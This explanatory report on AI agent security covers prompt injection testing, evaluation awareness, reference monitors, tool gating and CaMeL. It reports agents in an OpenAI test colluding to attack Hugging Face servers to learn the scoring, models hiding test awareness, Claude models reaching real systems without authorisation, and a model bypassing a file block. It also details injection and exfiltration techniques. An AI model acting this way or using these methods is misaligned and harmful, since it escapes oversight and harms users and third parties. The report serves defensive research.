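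OpenAI has responded to adaptive attackers by training its models against one. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that learned through self-play, which OpenAI then used to make GPT-5.6 more resistant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in GPT-Red's tests, up from 96.23%. The model may do less well against other kinds of attacker, because OpenAI trained it with the same kind used in these tests. In its tests of fixed jailbreaks, OpenAI guarded against this problem by generating half the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training.

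The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, argues that preventing injection is impossible in general but developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The results of Kurakin and colleagues fit this view. Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public contest succeed against recent Gemini models. Kurakin and colleagues built a stronger attacker from 16 agents in eight teams, which shared notes and their best results and had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. Within 150 tries, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attack in every scenario when weaker Gemini models ran it, but in only 87% when Gemini 4 Argon ran it. With all 320 tries, it resisted the attack in 66%. Three leading open-weight models resisted in 1%.

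Those figures probably overstate how easily the attacker could cause serious harm. The attacker was trying to trigger an unrelated and mostly harmless tool call, such as logging someone's vital signs while the agent was booking a tutoring session, which was less suspicious than a request for a password. The tests also ran without Google's protections outside the model. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker can combine harmless steps into a harmful act, such as listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals.

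### Why a test can understate the risk

Fixed lists of attacks become less useful for testing as models improve. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models score near the maximum, and Anthropic has retired a benchmark for the same reason. A high score on such a list may show only that the model has learned to resist older attacks.

A measured rate can also go out of date when the model changes, and a newer model can do worse than the one it replaces. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's score against known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. A company that upgraded would have seen its failure rate rise from 0.2% to 3.7%. A model can also change without getting a new name. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch.

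A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that some models do this. They may try to pass the test, or they may comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake, so the measured refusal rate can be too high or too low. *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, a study of about 32,000 runs on six models, found that cues suggesting a test or real use predicted changes in refusal, but it did not establish that the cues caused them.

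Testers can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal whether it has recognised a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers who examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any trace in its reasoning. Opus 5 mentions suspicions of being tested less often than its recent predecessors, but Anthropic doesn't know why, and its internal analysis still found unspoken awareness of graders. The tendency may be hard to remove. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a training run in which researchers filtered out examples of test awareness at an early stage, but the awareness still rose during training. None of this work measures the effect on injection rates, so there is no standard correction for rates measured in tests.

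The last common error is to apply a rate measured on a finished product to a system built directly on the API. Anthropic's *Prompt injection defenses* reports that browser attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. VentureBeat points out that customers who use Claude through the API do not get the browser product's safeguards. A developer who relied on the 1.4% figure would therefore underestimate the attack success rate almost sixfold.

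Products can also add their own weaknesses. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, the security company PromptArmor showed that a planted document could make the agent send confidential files to an attacker. VentureBeat reports that the agent sent them through Anthropic's own web address, which the product's network restrictions allowed. Testing the model by itself would not have exposed that route.

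### Why a test can overstate it

Test attackers often have advantages that real ones lack, such as practice on the target and many tries. Anthropic points out that a real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. An agent in use may also never open the page that contains the malicious text.

The choice of cases has a similar effect in tests involving malicious users. OpenAI builds some of its test sets from conversations that its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

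A tester's advantages over a real attacker are smaller when the target is a popular product. An attacker can buy access to the same product, rehearse in private, and send the victim only the text that worked. Lessons from one target also help with the next. When Kurakin and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon attack Gemini 3.8 Flash without stored strategies, the defender resisted in 35% of scenarios. That fell to 5% when the attacker could save what worked and reuse it in later scenarios. Repeated attempts are also risky for the attacker only if somebody is looking for them. Attack success rates measured in tests are therefore more likely to be too high for a private system with unusual tools than for a widely sold assistant.

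### What the large developers publish

The four largest Western developers of models have all published figures on prompt injection, but the figures count different things.

| Developer and system | Result | What it counts | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | 0.56% in coding, 0.54% in computer use, 3.70% in the browser | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards off | Adaptive program; professional red-teamers for the browser |
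| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% | Queries in which the model resisted | GPT-Red |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | 66% | Scenarios that held for 320 tries, outer defences off | 16 cooperating agents |
| Meta, LlamaFirewall | 1.75% | Attacks that succeeded with two safeguards on | AgentDojo |

Google's model looks far weaker than OpenAI's until the number of tries is taken into account, and then the order reverses. Google's attacker stopped after its first success in each scenario. If it used all 320 tries in every scenario where it failed, its 34 successes came from roughly 24,000 to 30,000 tries, a rate of 0.11% to 0.14%. OpenAI's result implies failures in 0.21% of queries. Neither order means much, because the attacks and tasks were different.

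"Safeguards on" can describe more than one configuration. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's May result for Opus 4.8 in the browser as 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The July system card repeats the 31.5% but gives 0.08% with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Meta's figure measures its safeguards more than any particular model, and is little evidence of how an agent with different safeguards would perform.

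Gray Swan's benchmark comes closer to measuring models on a common scale, but in the July results Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and tested competitors' models through public services that may have had them. A buyer can use the benchmark to shortlist models, but not to determine the failure rate of their own system.

### What a deployer should measure

A company that deploys an agent should test the whole system, with its actual instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends including connectors, document retrieval, file uploads and browsing tools. The company could set up a copy of the mail assistant with invented files and a dummy payment account. Testers would then place attacks in message bodies, attachments and stored files, and use each location to try to make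 the agent leak a file, send a false message or pay an invoice. The company should report the results for each of these nine scenarios separately.

Each scenario needs an adaptive attacker with a fixed budget. Testers should record how many attempts succeeded, how many attempts the first success took, and how much legitimate work the agent still completed. Realistic correspondence should make it harder for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

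A low attack success rate may mean only that the attacker was weak. This is a serious problem for companies without security specialists, because developers rarely release their best attack programs for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attacker that they could reproduce from public code. It succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outer defences on, while their own attacker succeeded in 6 within 25 tries. Running the same attacks on an older model with no safeguards is a sensible check. If they fail there too, the test provides almost no evidence about the newer system.

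There is no established schedule for repeating these tests. Dziemian says Gray Swan plans to update its benchmark every quarter because models outgrow the old version, and Google says it continuously searches for new attacks on its Workspace office software. For most companies, a reasonable compromise would be to run a full adaptive test each quarter and a quick test of previously successful attacks after every change. The quick test can reveal that something has got worse, but a good result doesn't show that new attacks would fail.

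The company should run a full test without waiting for the quarter to end after events such as a new model version, a new tool or permission, a change to the agent's instructions or safeguards, or any hijack in real use. It should also test again when a much more capable model becomes available to attackers, even if its own system is unchanged. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 tries in 73% of scenarios when the attacker was also Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in 34% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon.

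## The model as an untrusted component

A company can test its mail assistant every quarter and still not know how often the next attacker will succeed. But it can build the system to prevent some kinds of harm even when an attack succeeds. With the approved supplier list, for example, a hijacked agent can't pay an unlisted account, as long as it can't change the list.

In this argument, the model is an *untrusted component*, meaning a part of the system whose good behaviour the argument does not rely on. The designer picks a property the system should keep, such as "the agent never pays an unlisted account", and shows that it holds for every sequence of requests the model could write. The designer can check the argument by imagining that the attacker has replaced the model with their own program. If the property would still hold, the argument does not depend on the model's behaviour.

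A system can rely on its model for some properties without relying on it for all of them. If the company also wants accurate replies to customers, it has to rely on the model for that, because a list of approved accounts doesn't ensure accuracy.

### Neither malicious nor partly trusted

Designers can treat a model as untrusted without believing that it is malicious. An operating system stops a word processor from reading other users' files even when nobody suspects the word processor is malicious. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* neither assumes nor rules out that a model has the wrong goals, cheats on its tasks or contains a hidden backdoor. The security argument should hold in every case. Good behaviour is still valuable, since a model that rarely makes forbidden requests gets more work done and puts less strain on the checks around it.

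Under partial trust, by contrast, a company might let the agent pay invoices unchecked because it resists 99.5% of malicious emails. The safety of the company's money then depends on that number, which depends on the attacker used in the test. A stronger attacker can raise the attack success rate many times over, as Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 5 showed. Such an increase would invalidate an argument based on partial trust but would not affect the supplier-list argument.

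Designers sometimes have to trust the model in part, for example to give accurate replies, and then its measured failure rate matters. Relying on that rate is a mistake when ordinary code could guarantee the property.

### Reference monitors and the trusted computing base

Confining a program without relying on it to behave is a much older idea than language models. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer and run their own programs on it. Manufacturers had designed the existing controls to contain accidents, and every known team that had tried to break into such a system had succeeded. A panel advising the Air Force pointed out in 1972 that even a failed break-in would not show whether the system was secure. Nasr and colleagues made much the same point about defences for language models half a century later.

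The panel proposed a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. Programs must not be able to tamper with the monitor or bypass it, and it must be small enough to test and analyse completely. The panel added that any program exempt from the checks must be treated as part of the security machinery and meet the same standards.

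Engineers now call that machinery the *trusted computing base*, which is everything that has to work correctly for the security argument to hold. For an agent, it includes the operating system, the software that isolates the agent, the monitor, and the *policy* (the rules the monitor applies). The model is outside it, as are most tools and their outputs. A component is "trusted" in this sense if its failure would break the security guarantee, even if nobody has inspected it or has good reason to be confident in it.

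By 1975, computer scientists had drawn up a list of design principles for protecting information on shared machines. *Least privilege* means every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job, which limits the damage from an accident or an attack. *Complete mediation* means the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed.

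Another principle on the list was to refuse access unless a rule allows it. A mistake in such rules usually blocks something legitimate and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly unnoticed. The list also included minimising the mechanisms that users share, because information can leak between users through them.

### One request, step by step

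Suppose the mail assistant receives an email that appears to come from a supplier. The email says the supplier's bank details have changed, and its hidden text tells the assistant to pay an outstanding invoice to the new account immediately. The model follows the instruction, so it has been hijacked.

The model writes a request that names the payment tool, the invoice number, an amount of $4,800 and the attacker's account. No money has moved yet. The payment program holds the bank credentials where the model cannot read them, and the network blocks every other route to the bank. The request therefore has to go through the monitor.

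The monitor sorts the request into fixed fields and would reject it if any were missing or malformed. It then checks whose authority the agent is using in its own session record, which shows that a clerk in the accounts department started the agent to handle the day's post. The monitor ignores anything the model has written about its authority, since a hijacked model could write that the finance director had approved the payment.

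Next, the monitor looks up the policy, which allows an agent working for this clerk to pay an invoice if the invoice is in the accounts system, the amount matches, and the payment is going to the account on the supplier list. The account doesn't match, so the monitor refuses the payment, logs the request and sends the model a short error message. The monitor would also have refused if no rule had covered the request.

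If the account had matched, the monitor would have sent the checked fields directly to the payment program. It should not give the model a general approval and let it submit the payment, because the model could change the account number after the check.

A hijacked model can keep sending requests. It might try to add the attacker's account to the supplier list, so the agent must have no permission to edit that list. It might also send the monitor malformed requests, possibly thousands of them if there is no limit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the monitor to an operating system's kernel, which has to handle any call from a hostile program safely.

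The model might instead email a colleague and ask them to update the supplier's bank details. Emailing colleagues is part of the agent's job, and a monitor that checks recipients can't tell whether the message is deceptive. The system therefore guarantees only that the agent will not pay an unlisted account. The agent could still help an attacker persuade a person to pay one.

### The argument for enforcing security outside the model

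*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers from Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several universities, argues that all agents need protection of this kind. It begins with the poor record of defences inside the model. Researchers spent years trying to make image classifiers resist doctored pictures, but attackers repeatedly got past them, and have since done the same to language models with little extra effort. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always find a way past defences that rely on a model to tell instructions from data.

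Unlike an image classifier, an agent acts through other software, so engineers can block its requests there with computer security methods developed over decades. A rule enforced in that software works whether a bad request came from an injection, a mistake or a badly chosen goal. The paper concludes that engineers should enforce security rules outside the model and treat the model's resistance as an additional safeguard.

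The word "always" is the weakest part of this argument, because developers have made models much harder to hijack, and the best now rarely fail on fixed lists of attacks. But the conclusion requires only that nobody can show the failure rate will stay low against the next attacker, and the evidence on adaptive attacks supports that.

The conclusion also covers only what an agent does through its tools and other interfaces, as the paper acknowledges. If a jailbroken model explains to a user how to make a weapon, the reply itself is the harm. The user is allowed to receive replies, so a monitor that checks payments and file access would not stop it.

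### Two attacks and the principles they violated

The paper analyses eleven attacks on real products. In one, text from an untrusted document or website got into the memories of the ChatGPT app for macOS, which store the user's preferences for later conversations. From then on, the app sent everything the user discussed to the attacker's server. This was a failure of tamper resistance, because the app treated the memories as trusted but let outside content change them. The app could also contact any server at any time, even when the user's request didn't call for it, which violated least privilege, and no rule stopped it from sending private text to an outside party.

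Another attack used a hidden instruction in a code file to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leak secret keys from a developer's machine. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but Anthropic had mistakenly exempted one such command. The paper classes this as a failure of least privilege and of information flow. The approval check worked as designed but let the attack through because the policy behind it was wrong.

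All eleven attacks involved information going where it shouldn't, and the paper's summary table lists excessive privilege as one cause of six of them. The classification is loose. For example, the table omits least privilege for the ChatGPT attack, although the paper's discussion of that attack includes it.

It is also easy to name a violated principle after an attack has succeeded. The cases show that the principles describe real failures, but are weaker evidence that following them would have prevented the attacks and kept the products useful. The paper acknowledges that its proposed defence against one attack, which tricked an agent into running a command from a web page, would restrict the agent and leave users to make difficult security decisions.

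### Would a robust enough model be sufficient?

The paper argues that a model acting as its own guard has to infer what the user authorised from ambiguous language, and may behave differently from one run to the next, whereas a monitor compares each request with an explicit rule. This is its answer to the objection that a company might not need a monitor if developers can make models resistant enough. The paper accepts that defences inside the model can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that outside controls take engineering effort and make the system slower and less useful.

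Changing the model or its instructions can make a large difference. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure during one cybersecurity test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). But the remaining failures could matter in a large test. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, so a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven, or perhaps fewer, since the agents had encouraged one another.

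Anthropic found a smaller improvement when it recreated a scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions substantially less often, but still at what the company calls "concerning rates". Both models took them only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

A company could reasonably rely on the model alone if each failure, such as putting a newsletter in the wrong folder, does little harm and is easy to reverse. Relying on it alone is much harder to justify when a single failure could empty an account.

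### Can containment hold a capable agent?

A more serious objection to relying on outside controls is that a sufficiently capable agent may find flaws in whatever confines it, so containment could become less effective as models improve. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the hardest case for the paper's argument, because OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and switched off some of its usual safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package service, which could reach the internet to download packages.

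Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research later examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

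OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among them. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. A security argument that assumed nothing about the model would have covered this threat, which an argument limited to outside attackers would have missed.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three principles that failed:

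| Principle | What OpenAI had intended | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | Sandboxes could not connect directly to the internet | The package service could make unauthorised requests on the agents' behalf |
| Least privilege | Agents could fetch software packages | That access let them make arbitrary internet requests |
| Secure information flow | Agents worked separately | Agents could leave data in the service for others to read |

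Stricter permissions alone would not have kept the agents apart. METR notes that they could exchange messages with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, and that the package service was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. Following the old advice to minimise shared machinery, and giving each sandbox its own package source, would have removed this path between agents but required more computing and maintenance.

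The package service was also part of the trusted computing base, because the isolation of the sandboxes depended on it. It was a large, general-purpose product with undiscovered flaws, unlike the small, fully analysed monitor that the Air Force's advisers had in mind. After agents compromised the service in late June, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By the next day, agents were exploiting a different flaw.

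These details of the security failure come mainly from OpenAI. METR's investigation focused on the agents' behaviour and did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's technical report.

The paper replies to the objection by arguing that the incident does not show containment to be inherently ineffective. It says the principles must hold across the whole boundary, including shared services and indirect routes. It adds that explicit policies have advantages that trained behaviour lacks. People can explain a decision by pointing to a rule, and they can check the rules against a specification. If enforcement works, they can also tighten a policy without allowing anything it previously blocked. Training does not guarantee this. Opus 5.5, for example, improved at resisting injections but was worse at refusing malicious users.

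This reply is reasonable but hard to disprove, since a defender can blame any escape on an incomplete implementation. In practice, a company has to build containment without flaws that its own agents will find, and the incident suggests that this is very difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose software. Treating the model as untrusted means trusting the monitor and the surrounding software instead, which helps only if people can verify that software better than they can verify the model.

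For the mail assistant, they probably can. Its monitor handles a few kinds of request with fixed fields, and engineers can inspect a program that small thoroughly. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is much harder to contain, because it can probe the operating system, the virtual machine and every service it can reach. So the objection is strongest for the most capable general-purpose agents, which are also the ones that companies most need to contain.

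In its repairs, OpenAI accepts much of the objection. It designed its new research architecture on the assumption that any workload, service or computer may be compromised. Controls on the sandbox's network are separate from those on the wider cluster, and OpenAI is adding restrictions to stop workloads and services from changing their own network limits. In effect, it has started to treat the supporting services as untrusted too. The company now says that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

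Some failures of containment require no special ability from the model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which a Claude model reached the internet while working with a third-party test environment, then gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, explains that the models were told that the simulation was offline, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. These cases are weak evidence of whether capable agents can defeat good containment, because the boundary existed only in the instructions.

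### From a vague request to an enforceable policy

Even a perfect monitor needs a policy, and writing one for an agent is an unsolved problem. Raftari points out that describing an agent's scope in ordinary language does not constrain a program until someone turns the description into permissions, network routes and rules that code can apply. In a test he discusses, Google's Gemini was supposed to attack a fictional organisation that shared its name with a real company, but it guessed a password and got into the real company's service. A rule that identified the target by name would not have prevented this, but a list of permitted network addresses could have.

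Permissions are easier to set for a phone app than for an agent. A developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks, chooses its permissions from a list, and asks the user to accept them. An agent's task may not exist until the user types it, and it can change along the way. Suppose the clerk tells the mail assistant to "deal with this week's invoices and chase anything that looks wrong". The clerk hasn't said whether the agent may pay the correct invoices or only prepare them, or whether it may contact the supplier's bank. "Looks wrong" could mean an unfamiliar account number or a price that has doubled since last month.

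The monitor also works at a lower level than the request. It receives a file name, a recipient and some text, while the company may want a rule such as "do not share sensitive information". Code can block a file called "payroll", but it can't easily recognise a paraphrase of its contents in an email. Tracking where data came from can help, although this becomes difficult once a model has mixed several sources. Agents that can run programs may also have many ways to perform the same action, so blocking the email tool achieves little if the agent can write a script that sends mail.

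A company could ask a language model to translate each request into rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that this makes the trusted computing base unpredictable. The monitor would enforce whatever rules the model wrote, even if they didn't match what the user wanted. Many existing systems either enforce a formal policy reliably but need somebody to supply a correct one, or generate the policy with a model and do not validate it.

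Under the paper's proposed standard, a translation is correct if the request and the formal policy agree about whether to allow each action in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because two careful people may disagree about what the clerk's request permits. The paper therefore suggests seeking weaker guarantees. Developers would need to define terms such as "sensitive" and "trusted site" for each deployment. They might restrict how people phrase requests or policies to make the comparison more reliable. They would also need a limit on how far the policy can depart from the request, and a safe way to update it as the task develops.

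Until such methods exist, a company can have people write a fixed outer policy and let a model narrow it for each task. If the clerk's request concerns invoices, the generated policy might remove access to personnel files. The monitor would allow an action only if both policies permitted it, so a mistake by the model could make the agent less useful or leave it with unnecessary permissions, but could not give it permissions beyond the outer policy. The outer policy still has to permit everything that any legitimate task might need. For an agent that handles all the company's correspondence, that includes searching files, reading strangers' email and sending messages outside the company.

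## Which tools and data an agent may hold at once

The outer policy for the mail assistant lets one agent read strangers' email, search the company's files and write to anyone outside. An attacker can exploit all three permissions with a single email containing hidden instructions to find the supplier contracts and send them to an outside address. The policy allows every step. The company could avoid this by changing the assistant's permissions from task to task, so that it never has all three while it is reading a stranger's text.

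*Tool gating* means deciding, outside the model, which tools and data an agent can reach for a given task. It applies least privilege to each task separately. Account permissions are usually too broad to do this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. For example, the password to a company's mailbox lets an agent read, send and delete email, but a clerk who asks for a summary has authorised it only to read.

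### Forbidding a tool and removing it

The company could keep the send tool and instruct the model never to send files to outsiders, but the model would break that rule at some rate. If that led to five hijacks a year, as in the earlier example, any of them could send out a contract. Without the send tool, the five hijacks would still happen, but none could email a contract to anyone. That would remain true even if a better attacker raised the rate to 50%.

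*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) distinguishes gating, which determines what actions an agent can attempt, from checks on individual requests, which determine whether an attempted action may go ahead. In practice the two overlap, since a monitor that rejects every call to a tool has effectively removed it.

The guarantee has two conditions. The software must reject calls to any tool it has withheld, because a model can write the name of a tool that isn't on its list. The remaining tools must also be unable to do a withheld tool's job. Google's coding product Antigravity failed the second condition in November 2025. Willison describes how the product would not open certain files, including one that held passwords for cloud services. When two file-reading tools failed, the model printed the password file with a command-line tool.

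### Why combinations matter

Tools that are fairly safe separately can be dangerous together. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists four properties of agents like OpenClaw: they read untrusted content, continue tasks without asking, accept extensions, and often have access to files and credentials. Each is manageable alone, but together they make the agent insecure by default. A company that approves tools one at a time could easily miss the combined risk.

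Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simple test for one kind of harm, the theft of private data. An agent is vulnerable if it combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

GitHub's official set of tools for agents met all three conditions by itself. An attacker could post a request in a public project, and an agent that read it would look through the user's private projects and publish the projects' names. Users can also create the combination by accident. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, encourages users to mix tools from different makers, none of whom sees the whole set.

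Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other harms. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without a person's approval or another reliable check. "Changing state" covers actions such as paying an invoice or deleting a file, which can do harm even if no data leaves the company. Willison (2025) welcomed the addition of changing state in *New prompt injection papers* because the three conditions for data theft don't cover such actions.

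The table shows what happens when the company removes one tool at a time from the mail assistant.

| Tool removed | Are all of Willison's conditions still met? | Are all of Meta's properties still present? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outside mail | No, unless the files include outsiders' documents | No, with the same exception |
| File search | Yes, because the mailbox is also private | Yes |
| Sending mail | No, if nothing else can carry data out | Yes, because payments change state |
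| Paying invoices | Yes | Yes |

Removing outside mail is the only single removal that satisfies the Rule of Two, but reading that mail is the assistant's job. The company therefore has to remove or restrict several tools. Meta discusses a very similar assistant and offers three options. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without any sensitive data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The last option is the most practical for this company, provided that a person also checks payments before they go out. Limiting mail to trusted senders is a weaker protection, since an attacker may have broken into a supplier's mailbox.

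An agent can also move between configurations during a session. In Meta's example, it browses the internet without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because any malicious text from the browsing stage is still in the model's context. If the agent could communicate again, that text could make it send out what it had read in the internal systems.

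### An agent that can only delete

Suppose an agent reads messages in a public enquiries inbox and can delete spam. It has no other tools and no access to company files. The agent doesn't meet Willison's conditions for data theft, because it can't send anything. If the company doesn't count the enquiries as sensitive, the agent has only properties A and C, so it also satisfies the Rule of Two. Yet one malicious message could make it delete every genuine enquiry.

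Soon after praising the rule, Willison noticed this gap. Posting as simonw (2025), he objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can cause harm without any private data, and that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. The company could call the inbox a sensitive system, in which case the agent has all three properties and needs supervision, but the outcome then depends mostly on how the company defines "sensitive". Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. Here the better solution is to replace the delete tool with one that moves messages to a folder from which staff can restore them.

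### A read-only tool that leaks

A tool meant only for reading web pages can also send data out. To fetch a page, it must send the page's address to a server, and an attacker who owns the server can read whatever the address contains. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram showed that hidden text in a PDF could make Notion's agent collect a list of clients and their revenue, append it to a web address and pass the address to its search tool.

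Anthropic anticipated this attack in the Claude app. The app's fetch tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or that had appeared in earlier search or fetch results, so the model couldn't construct an address containing private data. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a way around the restriction. The attacker's website had a link for each letter of the alphabet and instructions to find the user's profile by following the links letter by letter. The agent spelled out the user's name this way, and the server recorded each request. The attack also extracted the user's home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

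Lists of approved websites can fail too. Antigravity's default list included a service that lets anyone set up an address and view the requests it receives. Salesforce's list included an expired domain, which researchers registered. In Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, the agent could email the user without approval, and an image in that email could send data to an attacker's server when the user opened the message.

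The label "read-only" is therefore a poor guide to whether a tool can leak data. For each tool, the company should ask which outsiders can observe the tool's requests and how much the agent can vary them. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing requests to prevent such leaks. It doesn't stop planted instructions from reaching the model, so they can still distort an answer. Willison thinks outgoing channels are usually the easiest of the three conditions to remove without making an agent much less useful.

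### Following the data

Rules about tools are crude because they block an agent that can read contracts from sending any message, even one that contains only office opening hours. *Information-flow control* instead labels individual pieces of data and checks those labels before the agent sends the data anywhere.

Two kinds of label matter most for agents. One records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the other records who may read it. When a program combines data, the result takes the stricter label in each case. If z is computed from x and y, then

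readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

and z is trusted only if both x and y are. Suppose the company's staff and a particular supplier may read a contract, while only the payroll team may read the salary file. A note based on both is then for the payroll team alone, and the software would block an attempt to send it to the supplier.

Labels must also cover information that a program reveals without copying it. If a program reads a salary file and replies "yes" when a salary exceeds $50,000 and "no" otherwise, the reply needs the file's label because it discloses something about the salary, even though it contains no figure from the file.

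Language models make this approach difficult. Any word a model writes may depend on anything in its context, so the only safe label for its output combines the labels of everything it has read. Once the mail assistant has read one stranger's email, all its later text is untrusted, and once it has opened the salary file, only the payroll team may read what it writes. Any notes it saves carry these labels into later sessions. Soon the software would have to block almost every useful action or let people override it constantly.

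Labeling each item in an agent's memory separately can slow the spread of untrusted text. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a memory store that tracks where each item came from, so that an agent can't later retrieve a stranger's claim as an established fact. But the labels mix again as soon as the model reads several items together. Keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions is more effective.

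### CaMeL, on one request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system built on this principle. CaMeL develops Willison's earlier "Dual LLM" design, in which the model that has tools never reads untrusted text, and a second model without tools reads it instead. Willison had seen little progress towards a robust solution in two and a half years, and he thought CaMeL broke that trend.

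Suppose a clerk asks the mail assistant to send the purchasing manager a summary of the paper supplier's latest email. The planning model sees only this request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program, here in simplified form:

```
email = find_latest_email(sender="paper supplier")
summary = reading_model("Summarise this email", email)
send_email(to="purchasing manager", body=summary)
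```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it under the name `email`, with a label that records its source. The planning model never sees the contents. The reading model then summarises the email, and the interpreter labels the summary as coming from the email. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the recipient and the text against the company's policy.

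If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the contracts, the reading model may follow it and write something strange in the summary. The model has no tool for finding or forwarding contracts, and the program contains no such step, so the attacker can corrupt the summary but can't add an action.

The attacker may still influence a more complicated program. If the program notifies the finance director whenever an email is urgent, the attacker can trigger the notification by writing an urgent email. If it takes a recipient or an account number from the email, the attacker can supply the value. The plan doesn't prevent this, so the company needs policies on what data may go into each tool.

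### How well CaMeL resists attacks

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. The tests used no data policies, so the results show the effect of the fixed plans alone. Putting CaMeL around each agent reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The improvement was largest for GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to 0.5%. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but this probably reflects AgentDojo's use of fixed attacks more than the model's resistance to attack.

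False data is harder to stop than false instructions. An attacker might format one email to look like two, so that the reading model takes an account number from the wrong place. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 25.0% with CaMeL's fixed plans. Adding data policies reduced the rate only to 23.1%, because the software dropped the "untrusted" label whenever the reading model extracted a value. A strict version, which also tracked indirect influence, stopped every attack. The labels evidently have to survive every step, since losing one can make a correct policy useless. According to the paper, complete policies are also much harder to write for real systems than for a test.

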